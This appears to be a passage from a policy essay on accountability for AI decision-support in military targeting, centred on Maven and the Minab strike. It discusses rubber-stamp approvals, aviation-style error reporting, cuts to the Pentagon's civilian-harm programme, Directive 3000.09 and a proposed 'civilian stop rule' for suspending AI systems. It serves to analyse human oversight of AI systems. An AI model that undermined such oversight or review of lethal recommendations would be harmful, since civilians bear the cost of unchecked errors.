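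Making an officer responsible for a decision without providing enough time or information only creates a moral crumple zone. As Stadelmann and colleagues note, a formal veto does not give a person meaningful control. The officer needs to be able to open the sources, ask for a new picture and return the file without having to justify the lost target to a superior who is counting strikes. A unit can check its own records for signs of this problem. If an officer has approved 3,000 nominations and refused none, refusing was probably difficult or the checks were superficial, although it is possible that every file was perfect.

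Written reasons would make the decision to approve a target easier to examine. Before approving, the officer could record what the object is, when somebody last saw it and which evidence did not come from the original database entry. At two minutes per target, 342 targets a day would take about 11 hours of officers' time. The question about evidence is the most useful, because an officer who cannot answer it has a reason to wait. The record becomes worthless if staff paste in the same sentence each time or let a language model write it. The use of a language model is a real possibility where standing orders tell staff to run every product through AI.

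### Getting people to report mistakes

Accountability can make people more careful before a decision, but fear of punishment can keep them silent afterwards. Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

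The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no such power, took over the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA does not use a report to punish a pilot unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a suspension or fine.

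A 2001 Danish law required air traffic controllers to report incidents and made it an offence not to. It also kept the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. According to Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law changed several things at once, so immunity may not explain the whole increase. More reports do not prove that there were fewer accidents, but they give investigators far more information.

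In targeting, a near miss would be a wrong target nomination that somebody stopped before the strike. An analyst who discovered that a supposed depot was a garage would report how the error got into the file and how many people had missed it. An office outside the unit's chain of command, with the necessary security clearance, would remove people's names from the report and warn other units. Writing a report might take 20 minutes, but the system would fail if nobody had a duty to act on the reports.

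CSET proposes that units appoint responsible-AI officers who would document system flaws and user mistakes and report them to a higher authority, much as safety officers do with mishaps. These officers would also teach colleagues about the software. CSET wants people who use such systems in lethal operations to pass qualifying examinations, and units to renew their certification regularly. It would also be sensible to recertify units whenever the supplier changes the model, as Maven's did in 2026. A responsible-AI officer whose career depends on a commander who wants more targets has a reason to understate problems, so someone outside the unit should write the officer's evaluation.

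The comparison with aviation is limited because an officer who approves a strike usually risks other people's lives, while a pilot who makes a mistake may die with the passengers. Families would rightly object if an officer who killed civilians could gain immunity by confessing quickly. Protection from punishment is easier to defend for near misses and honest errors that hurt nobody. After a deadly strike, armed forces could run two inquiries, one to find causes and one to consider discipline. The US military already does this after aircraft accidents. It can promise witnesses in the safety investigation that commanders will not use their statements to punish them, so the disciplinary inquiry has to gather its own evidence.

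The protection should not cover deliberate concealment or reckless conduct. If the commander who set the pace also decides which errors were honest, subordinates may not trust the promise.

### Commanders, buyers and suppliers

Most of these measures are useless if a general can waive them. An order that sets the pace of approvals could therefore state how many reviewers are available, how long each file will take and who accepted the risk. A staff might need an hour to write this. Investigators could then examine a senior person's decision as well as the analyst's clicks.

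In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, says leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, judging commanders by how many strikes they carry out rewards them for the wrong thing, as well as encouraging cursory reviews. Armed forces can hold people above the operator to account, as the US Navy did when it removed several senior commanders after its 2017 ship collisions. There is little evidence on whether doing so makes later commanders slow down, and generals may be reluctant to judge decisions they would have made themselves.

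The people who buy a system should also have to explain what they asked for. The Minab reports suggest that some users expected Maven to catch stale data, while Palantir says that was not its job. A contract could state who checks the age of records, how often the check must succeed and what warning appears when it cannot run. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose Pentagon-wide purchasing standards for reliability and for how easily people can monitor a system. Testing to those standards would delay purchases, and a supplier's software might still pass the tests but perform badly on older data in war.

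### The civilian-harm programme and its cuts

The Pentagon had already built an organisation to do some of this work. In 2022, after the Kabul strike and the New York Times investigation, it adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response action plan. ProPublica reports that about 200 people worked on the programme, including about 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. One former adviser put the budget at $7 million.

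Before an operation, the advisers were to map where civilians lived and moved, and to check and update the no-strike list. Afterwards, they were to help find the causes of harm and add the lessons to training. According to a former adviser's notes, Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered detailed reviews of strikes that had gone wrong and used them to change procedures.

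Critics of the programme said that the law of war already protected civilians and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. But when Hegseth polled top commanders in 2025 about cutting it, all of them wanted to keep it, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. He cut it anyway, and about 90% of it was gone by the start of the Iran war. Central Command later refilled "a handful" of posts for the campaign, but Erfan, citing Bloomberg, says no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

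*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. An assistant may help one person get through more allegations, but it cannot visit a village. Losing records also makes repeated faults harder to find.

Former officials told ProPublica that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths. They may be right, but many of them helped to build it, and it was still new when the cuts came. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, excluding deaths from its strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That toll can't be blamed on the cuts alone, because the number of strikes also rose sharply. Better evidence for the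 approach comes from Afghanistan, where civilian harm had earlier fallen after commanders acted on a study of its causes.

Members of Congress have warned that the cuts may break the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). By August 2026, the Pentagon was considering partly reversing the cuts. In September, the United States sent no delegation to NATO headquarters for a meeting of an international group on protecting civilians that it had helped to found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

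### What current rules require

The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test these weapons realistically and make the controls understandable to trained operators. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive applies to functions that find or rank targets when they are part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but it does not impose these duties on separate software that gives an officer a target list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend it for this reason. Officers who use such software must still obey the law of war and their other orders.

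The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 may narrow the gap. It would make the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that influence planning, target development, the choice of weapons or recommendations to attack, according to Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The extended policy would cover much of what Maven does, but its effect would depend on what it requires users to check.

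The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration covers decision support and calls for clearly defined uses, rigorous testing, methods that others can audit, and training that reduces the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states follow it.

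Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, but the talks create no new duty for an officer using Maven today. If they lead to rules that apply only when a machine attacks without human approval, the rules will not cover most decision support. A state could then avoid the rules by having an officer approve each target, even if the officer has only 20 seconds to decide.

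Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" that would apply whether a person or a machine selected the target. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation. The Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality. After Minab, such a rule could have prompted a search for other outdated entries while the campaign continued.

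A suspension would slow operations, and returning to manual work might cause other errors. Commanders who depend on the software would have a strong reason to dispute the evidence of harm, so an outside body would need the power to trigger the suspension. Even then, a mistaken strike would not lead to a suspension if everyone still believed it had hit the right target.
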